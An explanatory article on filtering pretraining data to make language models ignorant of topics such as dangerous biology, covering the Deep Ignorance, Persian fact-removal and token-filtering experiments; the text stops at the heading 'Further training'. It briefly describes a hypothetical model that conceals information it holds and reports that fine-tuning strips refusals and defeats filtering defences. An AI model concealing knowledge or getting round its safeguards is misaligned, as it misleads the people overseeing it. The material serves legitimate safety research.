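# How deliberate gaps in pretraining data affect what language models know, believe and conceal

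## How language models learn from text, and why some text is left out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It gets this ability, and most of what it can state about the world, from training on a very large body of writing. Developers and researchers sometimes remove a topic, such as laboratory methods for growing a dangerous virus, before training starts. This leaves a gap in the data, and a model trained on the remaining text is called a filtered model. To find out what the gap did, researchers compare the filtered model with an unfiltered twin, a model of the same design and training length whose data had no gap. The filtered model may lack the information entirely, work it out from related text, hold a false belief about the topic, invent answers, or carry information that its ordinary answers do not show. These outcomes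 are easy to confuse because of how models turn text into knowledge.

### From text to weights

A model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words break into several. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI built it with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens for the company's Beam model.

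The model is a long series of calculations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, mostly start out random. Beam has 501.3 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token. Given a run of tokens, the model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts the weight in that direction. Beam's pretraining adjusted the weights roughly 470,000 times, using about 50 million tokens each time.

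Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if " Neptune" is one token in the text "The planet beyond Uranus is Neptune", an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over Beam's vocabulary gives it a probability of 1 in 151,936, for a loss of 17.2 bits. If training raises the probability to one quarter, the loss falls to 2 bits, and at one half it is 1 bit. A model's loss is the average over many tokens. Reflection AI reports it per byte of text because different vocabularies split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. " Neptune" takes up eight bytes, including its leading space, so 2 bits is 0.25 bits per byte.

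Loss measures how well a model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. Training on an old book that counts seven planets makes the model more likely to predict "seven" in similar contexts, regardless of the actual number. A document missing from the data contributes no loss, so it causes no weight updates, and ordinary training leaves nothing in the weights to indicate that the document is missing.

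When many documents state the same fact in different words, they push the model's weights in similar directions, until the model can complete a sentence that none of those documents contained. The weights do not store facts as a list of sentences, but the model can also memorise passages that recur word for word, which is one reason Reflection AI deleted duplicates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Both findings are reasons to act on the data before training begins.

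### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Only 13.7 trillion of those tokens were distinct, so the model trained on much of the text more than once.

After pretraining, the model goes through a shorter stage of training on selected data. Researchers often call this stage annealing, because the weight adjustments shrink towards zero during it; Reflection AI uses the broader name midtraining. Beam's midtraining ran for 950 billion tokens, about 4 percent of the pretraining total. In the first and larger part, nine tenths of the data was new, most of it code, science and mathematics. The remaining tenth was good pretraining text, repeated so that the model would not lose what it had learned. Other language models had rewritten or generated much of the new material.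 A gap in pretraining data may therefore not last, because the missing topic can return in a textbook added at this stage or in synthetic text from a model without the gap.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The grader rewards refusals of harmful requests. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests in its tests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. This training influences which answers the model gives, but a model that refuses to describe a laboratory procedure may still have every step of it in its weights.

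Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of text and for a narrower purpose. Training on example answers during post-training is one form of it. A hospital might also fine-tune a finished model on its own records, or an attacker might fine-tune one to stop refusing requests.

Anyone with the skill and the computers can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are publicly available for download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which gives this definition, is a joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It treats release as irreversible, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall the copies of an open one. It also warns that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove a model's refusals. Before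 releasing its Inkling models, the company Thinking Machines trained variants that would comply with harmful requests. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that refusal is not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

### Reasons for leaving text out

Safety researchers discuss misuse more than any other reason for leaving text out. For gpt-oss, whose weights are open, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Those cuts reduce coverage of a subject without removing it, so a model may still learn a fact that remains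 in half of its original documents.

Protecting privacy requires a different kind of removal, because personal details appear in text on every subject. OpenAI describes filters that "reduce personal information" in the training data in its documentation for GPT-5, but does not claim that they remove all of it.

Copyright produces gaps that depend on who owns a text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that the company's web crawler respects robots.txt files "where appropriate". Website owners use these files to list pages that crawlers should not visit. The crawler also does not access pages behind paywalls or passwords. If only one newspaper covered an event and that newspaper opts out, the event may be missing from the data even though nobody chose to exclude it.

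Governments can require removal too. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a security standard telling developers to reject any source of training text if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Chinese rules on online content classify as illegal any text that subverts state power or undermines national unity.

Finally, researchers remove text to run controlled experiments. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, so any difference in what they know must come from the filtering.

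### Current practice

Most of the text that developers discard is removed for quality reasons. Reflection AI started with 111 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion. Filtering with simple rules on features such as document length and word length reduced this to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score quality reduced it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the original amount.

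A quality filter can remove a topic by accident, though none of these steps was aimed at one. Reflection AI found that a widely used set of quality rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the technical web text it kept for each of mathematics, code and science. Rules written for prose can classify formulas and program listings as damaged text, so the company gave each field its own filters.

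The deliberate removals from Beam's data were narrower. Reflection AI removed adult content, sensitive personal data and program code under restrictive licences. It also removed documents that overlapped heavily with its test questions, so that Beam could not score well just by memorising answers. The company says it has left filters for individual kinds of harm to future models. Beam correctly answered 52 percent of 107 virology laboratory questions, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. This score shows how much specialist knowledge can remain in a model whose developer filters out adult content and personal data. Measuring how much a virology filter would have removed would require comparing Beam with an otherwise identical model trained without virology data.

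Developers publish little about the text they leave out. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025 and found mentions of curating data for safety in six. The shortest mentions were one to three sentences long and the longest took up a dedicated section, and some concerned later training stages instead of pretraining. Developers may also filter data without documenting it. But model cards often omit how much text the filter removed, which makes it hard to explain why some filtered models know far less about dangerous biology while the filter on gpt-oss appears to have had little effect.

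The 2026 frameworks differ in how much they expect from filtering. Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences for open-weight models, arguing that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. They recommend combining it with other measures, since a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a search tool or a user supplies. They also point out that nobody has yet established which training text produces which capability.

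Thinking Machines is more cautious and calls the matter an open research question. Its case for filtering is that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental findings, such as conditions, reagents and results, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. The case against is that a capable model may use general reasoning to re-derive what the filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too closely connected to separate. How well a filter works would then depend on the topic, since arbitrary measurements should be easier to withhold than a conclusion that follows from facts still in the data.

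### A thought experiment: the missing planet

In a hypothetical case, a developer removes every passage about Neptune, and every count of the planets that includes it, from all stages of a model's training data. The developer keeps records of Uranus's orbit, which show the planet drifting from the path that Newton's laws predict when only the Sun and the other known planets pull on it. When asked after training how many planets orbit the Sun, the model answers "seven".

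The model may not know about an eighth planet. The remaining text names the planets from Mercury to Uranus, and "seven" is the most likely continuation after seven names. The model's weights may contain nothing about whether an eighth planet exists.

A model with a false belief would produce the same word. Astronomy books of the 1780s and 1790s counted seven planets, which was correct for their time, and a filter for Neptune would not remove them. A model could learn from such books that there are only seven planets. It would then deny that an eighth exists when asked directly, describe Uranus as the outermost planet, and perhaps attribute Uranus's irregular orbit to poor measurements.

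The same example can illustrate concealment. Suppose a few pages about Neptune slipped past the filter, or the model inferred the planet's existence from the orbit of Uranus, and post-training then rewarded the answer "seven" to the question of how many planets there are. The model has the information and could give it without further training, but it gives the wrong number.

The gap also did not make "seven" inevitable. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used deviations in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of it. A model trained on the same records and on Newtonian mechanics has the premises it needs to answer "eight". It might still reason wrongly, as Le Verrier did when he attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The answer "eight" would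 also be ambiguous, because the model could have learned it from a single page that the filter missed, without inferring anything. A single answer is not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers can gather more evidence by asking follow-up questions, comparing the model with its unfiltered twin, training it further, or using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

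Ignorance is a lack of information about a topic compared with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A false belief is a wrong claim that the model repeats when asked in different ways and relies on in its other answers. Concealment is withholding or misstating information that the model has and could give without further training. Even when every filter has removed a fact, a model can recover it by inference. This is called out-of-context reasoning when the premises are spread across many training documents and none of them is in the prompt.

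## What counts as a gap, from whole documents to single tokens

The developer in the Neptune example removed every passage about the planet. A real filter needs a rule for what to cut, and that rule determines which evidence stays in the data.

Most filters delete whole documents. A classifier scores each document, and the developer discards those above a threshold. Such a filter would remove an encyclopedia article on Neptune but would probably keep a history of space travel that gives the planet one sentence. A narrower rule deletes only sentences that link two things. To hide the fact that Neptune is a planet, a developer could delete each sentence containing both "Neptune" and "planet". The sentence "Voyager 2 flew past Uranus in 1986 and Neptune in 1989" would remain, even though it strongly suggests that Neptune is a planet.

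Deleting every sentence that names Neptune would remove the Voyager sentence, along with its information about Uranus. It would leave descriptions that never use the name, such as "the body that disturbs the orbit of Uranus". A filter can instead blank out single tokens and keep the rest of the sentence. The Voyager sentence would then have a hole after "1986 and", but the remaining words would still suggest that the probe visited something else three years later.

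*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme version of removing mentions. Its method replaces the names of people, places and events throughout the pretraining text with placeholders, so the model cannot attach facts to names. The method also replaces the names in users' questions, and a program restores the names in the answer.

### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed the same 500 facts in several ways to find out how much text they had to delete before a fact was really missing. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some of the original English data so that the model would keep what it had learned. They removed the facts only from the Persian text.

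Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton. The mildest intervention deleted sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. A stronger one deleted every sentence that named the subject. A variant replaced those sentences with neutral ones, so the training data still contained the name but none of the facts. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer.

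Even with a fixed list of facts, the researchers had to include variants such as "Picasso" for "Pablo Picasso", and both "physics" and "cosmology" as Stephen Hawking's field, because any variant they missed would have stayed in the data. They also avoided some very common subjects. Filtering out Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have removed about 6 percent of all tokens, enough to distort the language the model was learning.

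The model had to pick the right answer from five options. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other large Iranian cities when the question was where an Iranian was born. Random guessing gives 20 percent, but the English model scored 26 percent before any Persian training, so 26 percent is the more realistic baseline.

| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian, if right in English | Correct in Persian, if wrong in English |
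|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with subject and answer deleted | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences naming the subject deleted | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject kept in neutral sentences | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

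Persian training on the complete text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the floor. Deleting the sentences that contained both subject and answer removed only 6.6 of those points. The rest is unlikely to have come from English, because the model was right in Persian on 30.1 percent of the facts it got wrong in English (last column). This figure fell to the floor only when every sentence naming the subject was deleted. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had connected names and answers across sentence boundaries. A biography might name Einstein in one sentence and continue "He died in Princeton" in the next, and a filter that checks one sentence at a time keeps both.

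In the control, random deletion removed nearly as many tokens as deleting the subjects did, and accuracy did not fall. This rules out the simpler explanation that the model did worse because it had less text.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in larger models. The researchers reran short stretches of the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They picked facts that the model had first learned during a given stretch and replaced every document in it that named both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on those facts dropped, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The remaining accuracy may have come from earlier training data, which the researchers had left unchanged, or from links that run through several documents, but not from neighbouring sentences, since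 whole documents were replaced. Replacing every document that named either the subject or the answer suppressed the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents in the stretch.

A plain search for names also misses text that refers to the subject in other words. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from English Wikipedia, labels mentions with the help of coreference resolution, which works out whom a phrase like "the physicist" refers to. Its index finds relevant passages better than string search does. *LMEnt* also found that models learn facts better when the text names the subject outright, so they probably learn less from the passages a name search misses than from those it finds. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that how often a fact appears in the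 training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. Cutting a fact from a thousand mentions to ten should therefore make recall much less likely, without ruling it out.

### What crossed over from English

After every Persian sentence naming a subject was removed, the model's main remaining source for facts about that subject was its English training. Some of that knowledge carried over to Persian. The model was right in Persian on 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 percent of those it did not, a difference of 15.5 points. The difference was only 3.4 points for the English model, which should have shown a similar one if the cause were just that some facts are easier.

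The facts that transferred were mostly about famous subjects. Transfer stayed near the floor for facts whose subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, and reached 46 to 51 percent for those whose subject appeared 100,000 to 10 million times. The typical Persian-related subject, such as a historical figure from Iran, appeared 284 times in English, while the typical globally known subject appeared 196,000 times. Transfer was 25.0 percent for the Persian-related facts and 41.5 percent for the others.

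A filter for a single language may therefore create only a partial gap, at least for subjects that appear often in another language's text. English and Persian use different scripts, and Oji and colleagues leave open whether more facts would transfer between languages that share one.

The result for neutral sentences is less certain. Keeping the name but not the facts lowered accuracy to 28.0 percent, perhaps because the repeated sentences taught the model a shallow, Persian-only version of the subject. But when the test used questions instead of statements, this model did slightly better than the one that had never seen the name in Persian.

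### Recall and precision

A list of names can define a gap that covers 500 facts. A topic such as virology has no such list, so developers rely on classifiers, which miss some on-topic text and remove some off-topic text. Recall is the share of on-topic text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that is on topic.

Suppose a corpus has 500 billion tokens and 1 percent of them, or 5 billion, are about a dangerous topic. A filter with 95 percent recall removes 4.75 billion of those tokens and leaves 250 million, or about 2,500 books of 100,000 tokens each. Raising recall to 99 percent would still leave 50 million.

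The less precise a filter is, the more harmless text it removes. A filter that removes T tokens of on-topic text at precision P also removes T × (1 − P) / P tokens of harmless text. If T is 4.75 billion, that is about 0.5 billion harmless tokens at 90 percent precision, 4.75 billion at 50 percent, and 19 billion, or nearly 4 percent of the whole corpus, at 20 percent. A classifier is most likely to err on text that resembles its target, so much of the harmless text removed by a virology filter would be ordinary biology and medicine.

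Real filters can be this imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44 percent at 98 percent recall for the biology classifier behind EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The classifier led to the removal of over 8 percent of the training data.

Shilov and colleagues also measured the effect of text that a filter misses. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the topic to remove, and let a chosen share of the Spanish text through. The model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly when even a little got through. A language may be a harsh test, though, because almost any Spanish story teaches grammar and common words that help the model predict the others. If a topic consists of separate laboratory findings, a missed document should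 mostly teach the findings it contains.

Developers also have to decide where a topic ends. In a second experiment, the same team removed biology, 3.7 percent of the tokens, from the English Wikipedia data used to train a model. A weak filter cut only the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also cut medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, which contain a good deal of biology. The strict filter made the model worse at biology than the weak one did, as intended, but it also reduced the model's performance more in the neighbouring sciences.

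### Filtering single tokens

Much of this waste comes from filtering whole documents, which discards a lot of harmless text and still lets scattered medical passages through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used educational web text for training. About 77 percent of the documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged 18 percent, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

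A model can learn from scattered passages. Rathi and Radford cite OpenAI's GPT-2, which picked up some basic French after training on English documents that contained occasional French phrases.

The researchers aimed to remove medicine and keep biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

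A sparse autoencoder was used to label single tokens. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a larger set of components, called latents, only a few of which may be active at a time. Because of this limit, a latent often responds to a recognisable kind of text, such as references to medical research.

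Rathi and Radford took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They had one language model describe what each latent responds to and another decide which descriptions were medical. They then discarded latents with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any adjacent token on which at least one medical latent was active, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This way, the procedure can label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is obviously medical.

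Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels (distillation). The classifier combines two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on both sides determine whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing. A simple linear model then assigns the label from their combined activations.

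The best version scored 0.894 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model, scored 0.812. Training the small models partly on medical papers helped.

Once the tokens are labeled, there are two ways to filter one. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but skips the weight update for predicting it. In "The doctor prescribed warfarin for the clot", the model wouldn't be trained to predict "warfarin", but it would still use the word as context for predicting what follows, and could learn something about it that way. Removal also skips the update, but replaces the token with a placeholder. This keeps "warfarin" out of the context, but the model then has to learn from a sentence with a missing word.

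### Document and token filtering compared

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at many thresholds, which removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. At every level of reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. A language model judged the token-filtered models' open-ended answers to common health questions to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

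*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared document and token filtering for the same subject in models of four sizes, up to about 1 billion parameters. It measured how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, relative to an unfiltered model. On medicine, document filtering raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.39, and token filtering raised it roughly twice as much, by 2.39 to 3.04. But token filtering also raised the loss on biology about twice as much, by 0.61 to 1.01, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 for document filtering.

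These results confirm that token filtering removes more, but they are weaker evidence that it removes more selectively, because knowledge of biology fell in about the same proportion as knowledge of medicine. However, Glarou and Jaggi used one or two filter settings instead of a full range, so they did not compare the two methods at settings that reduced medical knowledge equally, as Rathi and Radford did.

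### The compute slowdown

The best-known result of Rathi and Radford is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine in their largest model. The slowdown compares the computation spent on a filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C_f / C_b, where L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)

Here C_f is the training compute of the filtered model and L_f is its loss on medical text. C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches that same loss. To find C_b, the researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, so the researchers could use the line to read off the compute for any given loss.

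Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown. As an invented example, suppose the unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Suppose also that, at equal compute, medical loss is 2.5 for the unfiltered model and 3.9 for the filtered one. The slowdown is then (3.9 / 2.5)^(1/0.05), or about 7,300. If the filtered model's loss were 2.96, the slowdown would be only about 30, which happens to match the figure Rathi and Radford report for document filtering.

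The result is easier to picture as model size. In these experiments, training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with roughly the square of model size. A model with one seven-thousandth of the compute would therefore be about 84 times smaller. This means the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million would. The smallest model in the stated range has 61 million parameters, so the estimate probably relies on extrapolating below that range. I would trust the 7,000 figure only as an order of magnitude.

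## Ignorance and how it is measured

A filtered model is ignorant of a topic to the extent that an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data has information about the topic that the filtered model lacks. A low test score alone cannot establish this. A small model may fail virology questions because models of its size learn little virology from any data. If the unfiltered model fails them too, the filter made no measurable difference.

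A filtered model can also score below its twin for reasons other than ignorance. If the filter deleted most exam papers along with text on the topic, the model may handle multiple-choice questions badly. If post-training rewarded refusals, it may decline to answer anything that mentions a pathogen. If the filter cut too much text, the model may be worse at reading and reasoning in general. Researchers can check for these problems by training both models on the test format, using models without refusal training, and comparing scores on unrelated subjects. They can also put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, after which a model that lacks only the information should answer about as well as its twin.

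### From scores to knowledge

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25 percent. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report on an experiment at Anthropic, correct for this by subtracting the chance score from both models' scores:

share retained = (a_f − c) / (a_u − c)

Here a_f is the accuracy of the filtered model, a_u is the accuracy of its unfiltered twin, and c is the accuracy of random guessing.

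The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. Dividing the filtered model's k by the twin's gives the formula above. For example, a twin that scores 55 percent knows 40 percent of the answers, and a filtered model that scores 40 percent knows 20 percent, so it has retained half of what the twin knows.

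The formula overestimates a model's knowledge when the options give away the answer. A model that can rule out implausible options scores above 25 percent without knowing the subject.

### Why missing text should produce ignorance

The argument that filtering makes a model ignorant of a specialised topic has three premises: the model gets its information about the topic only from text, the filter removes that text, and nothing in the remaining text implies what the filter removed. If all three hold, the model has no way to learn the information.

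The claim about text holds for a new model only if the filter covers every stage of training and nobody later supplies the information in the prompt.

The usual evidence that the filter removes the text is its recall on a set of labelled documents. This evidence is weak if those documents do not resemble the web pages that make up most of the training data.

The hardest question to check is whether the remaining text implies the topic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work with the company AE Studio, raises the possibility that some dangerous abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Test scores are only indirect evidence of this. If a filtered model scores at chance, it learned little of what the test measures, whether from documents the filter missed or by inference from the remaining text. If it scores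 above chance, it could have learned in either way, or the answer options may have given some answers away.

### The WMDP-Bio test

EleutherAI and Anthropic both tested their filters with questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. They left out sensitive and export-controlled information and asked about material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The public biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

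A low score on WMDP-Bio is therefore a proxy for ignorance of dangerous biology, and it may be a loose one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory tasks. It also describes the test as largely saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the test barely distinguishes between them.

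A test-taker can also guess many of the answers from the options alone. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. When the researchers showed three language models the options without the questions, the models picked the right one 50 to 55 percent of the time. At least one of them, Llama 3.3, could not have memorized the test, because its training data ends before the test came out.

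EleutherAI made two corrections. It set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. It also created a cloze test, a version that doesn't show the model the list of options. The researchers gave the model the question followed by one possible answer at a time, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. This worked for 1,076 questions. The others, such as those with the answer "both A and C", made sense only with all the options visible.

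### The Deep Ignorance models

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained the models for *Deep Ignorance* from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The annealing stage used the remaining 50 billion, half from web pages and the rest mostly from academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions and answers. The researchers included extra scientific text so that the unfiltered model would learn enough about the topic for a comparison. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens, with a little text repeated to replace what had been removed.

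The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from research papers on the target topic. A classifier then assesses the whole text of each document that contains at least two of the terms, and clears the harmless ones. The term search flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents.

The strong filter deletes every flagged document without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same during pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing, where it deletes 4.96 percent of the documents and replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier cleared. Even with both flagging and classification during pretraining and annealing, filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

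The filter's 98 percent recall comes from tests of the term search in which most of the target documents were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The tests also included ordinary web pages, but EleutherAI had chosen them from pages that the term search flagged, so they provide little evidence about the pages it misses. The filter was also built partly from papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so it closely targeted the material on the test, an advantage few other filters would have.

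| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Cloze version, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
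| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the cloze version. Random guessing on 1,076 questions would score between 22.4% and 27.6% 19 times out of 20, and both models scored in that range.

The filtered models did better when the questions included answer options. By the guessing formula, the unfiltered twin knew the answers to 24 percent of the 868 questions, the strongly filtered model 14 percent and the weakly filtered one 12 percent. By this estimate, the filtered models knew half as much as the twin or slightly more.

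Some of that remainder is probably guessing. EleutherAI set a question aside only if all three language models guessed the answer, so the 868 still include questions that one or two of them could guess. Its figures imply that the three models would get between 26.8 and 33.5 percent of the 868 right without seeing the questions. The strongly filtered model retained about 53 percent of the twin's knowledge if the chance score is 26.8 percent, but only about 20 percent if it is 33.5 percent. The lower chance score is perhaps more realistic, because the three models are much larger than EleutherAI's and may be better at guessing.

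Setting aside the guessable questions also discards evidence of real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, describes a question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer from the other three that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject. EleutherAI's results suggest that knowledge played a large part, because the strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 guessable questions by 24 points and would not have affected a trick such as choosing the longest answer.

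### Ruling out other explanations

The filtered model could have scored lower because the filter removed many multiple-choice questions from its training data, leaving it with less practice at the test format. To check, EleutherAI trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions, excluding any that the term search flagged. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered model from 33.9 to 35.8 percent, so the gap stayed just under 10 points.

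Refusals cannot explain the gap, because these models had no refusal training. A general loss of skill is also unlikely, since the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1, while the other general scores stayed close to the twin's or rose. The weakly filtered model gained 7 points on LAMBADA, a test with no obvious link to biology, so two training runs can differ for reasons that have little to do with the removed topic.

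The clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked information, and not the ability to use it, comes from a test in which researchers gave them the information. EleutherAI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Their difficulty without it therefore did not come from an inability to understand the questions or the technical text.

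This result is less welcome to a developer who wants a model to be unable to help with a dangerous topic. EleutherAI could make the filtered models fail even with the abstract in the prompt by adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on a chosen topic. But a model that fails with the answer in its prompt lacks more than knowledge. Fine-tuning on biology papers and also putting the abstract in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tested.

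EleutherAI also tried to bring out hidden knowledge without supplying any, by placing 16 worked examples before each question or adding a string of tokens optimised to produce correct answers. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one under both methods. Optimised changes to the models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. EleutherAI suspects that these changes taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. Such tests can still miss information that a probe would find, as *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports for a filtered genome model.

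All these results are limited by the unfiltered twin's modest knowledge of biology. EleutherAI stopped training the twin once it passed 50 percent on the full test. It scores 43.0 percent on the 868 questions, compared with 64.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text. A filter might leave more knowledge behind in a model whose unfiltered twin has expert knowledge.

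### Further training

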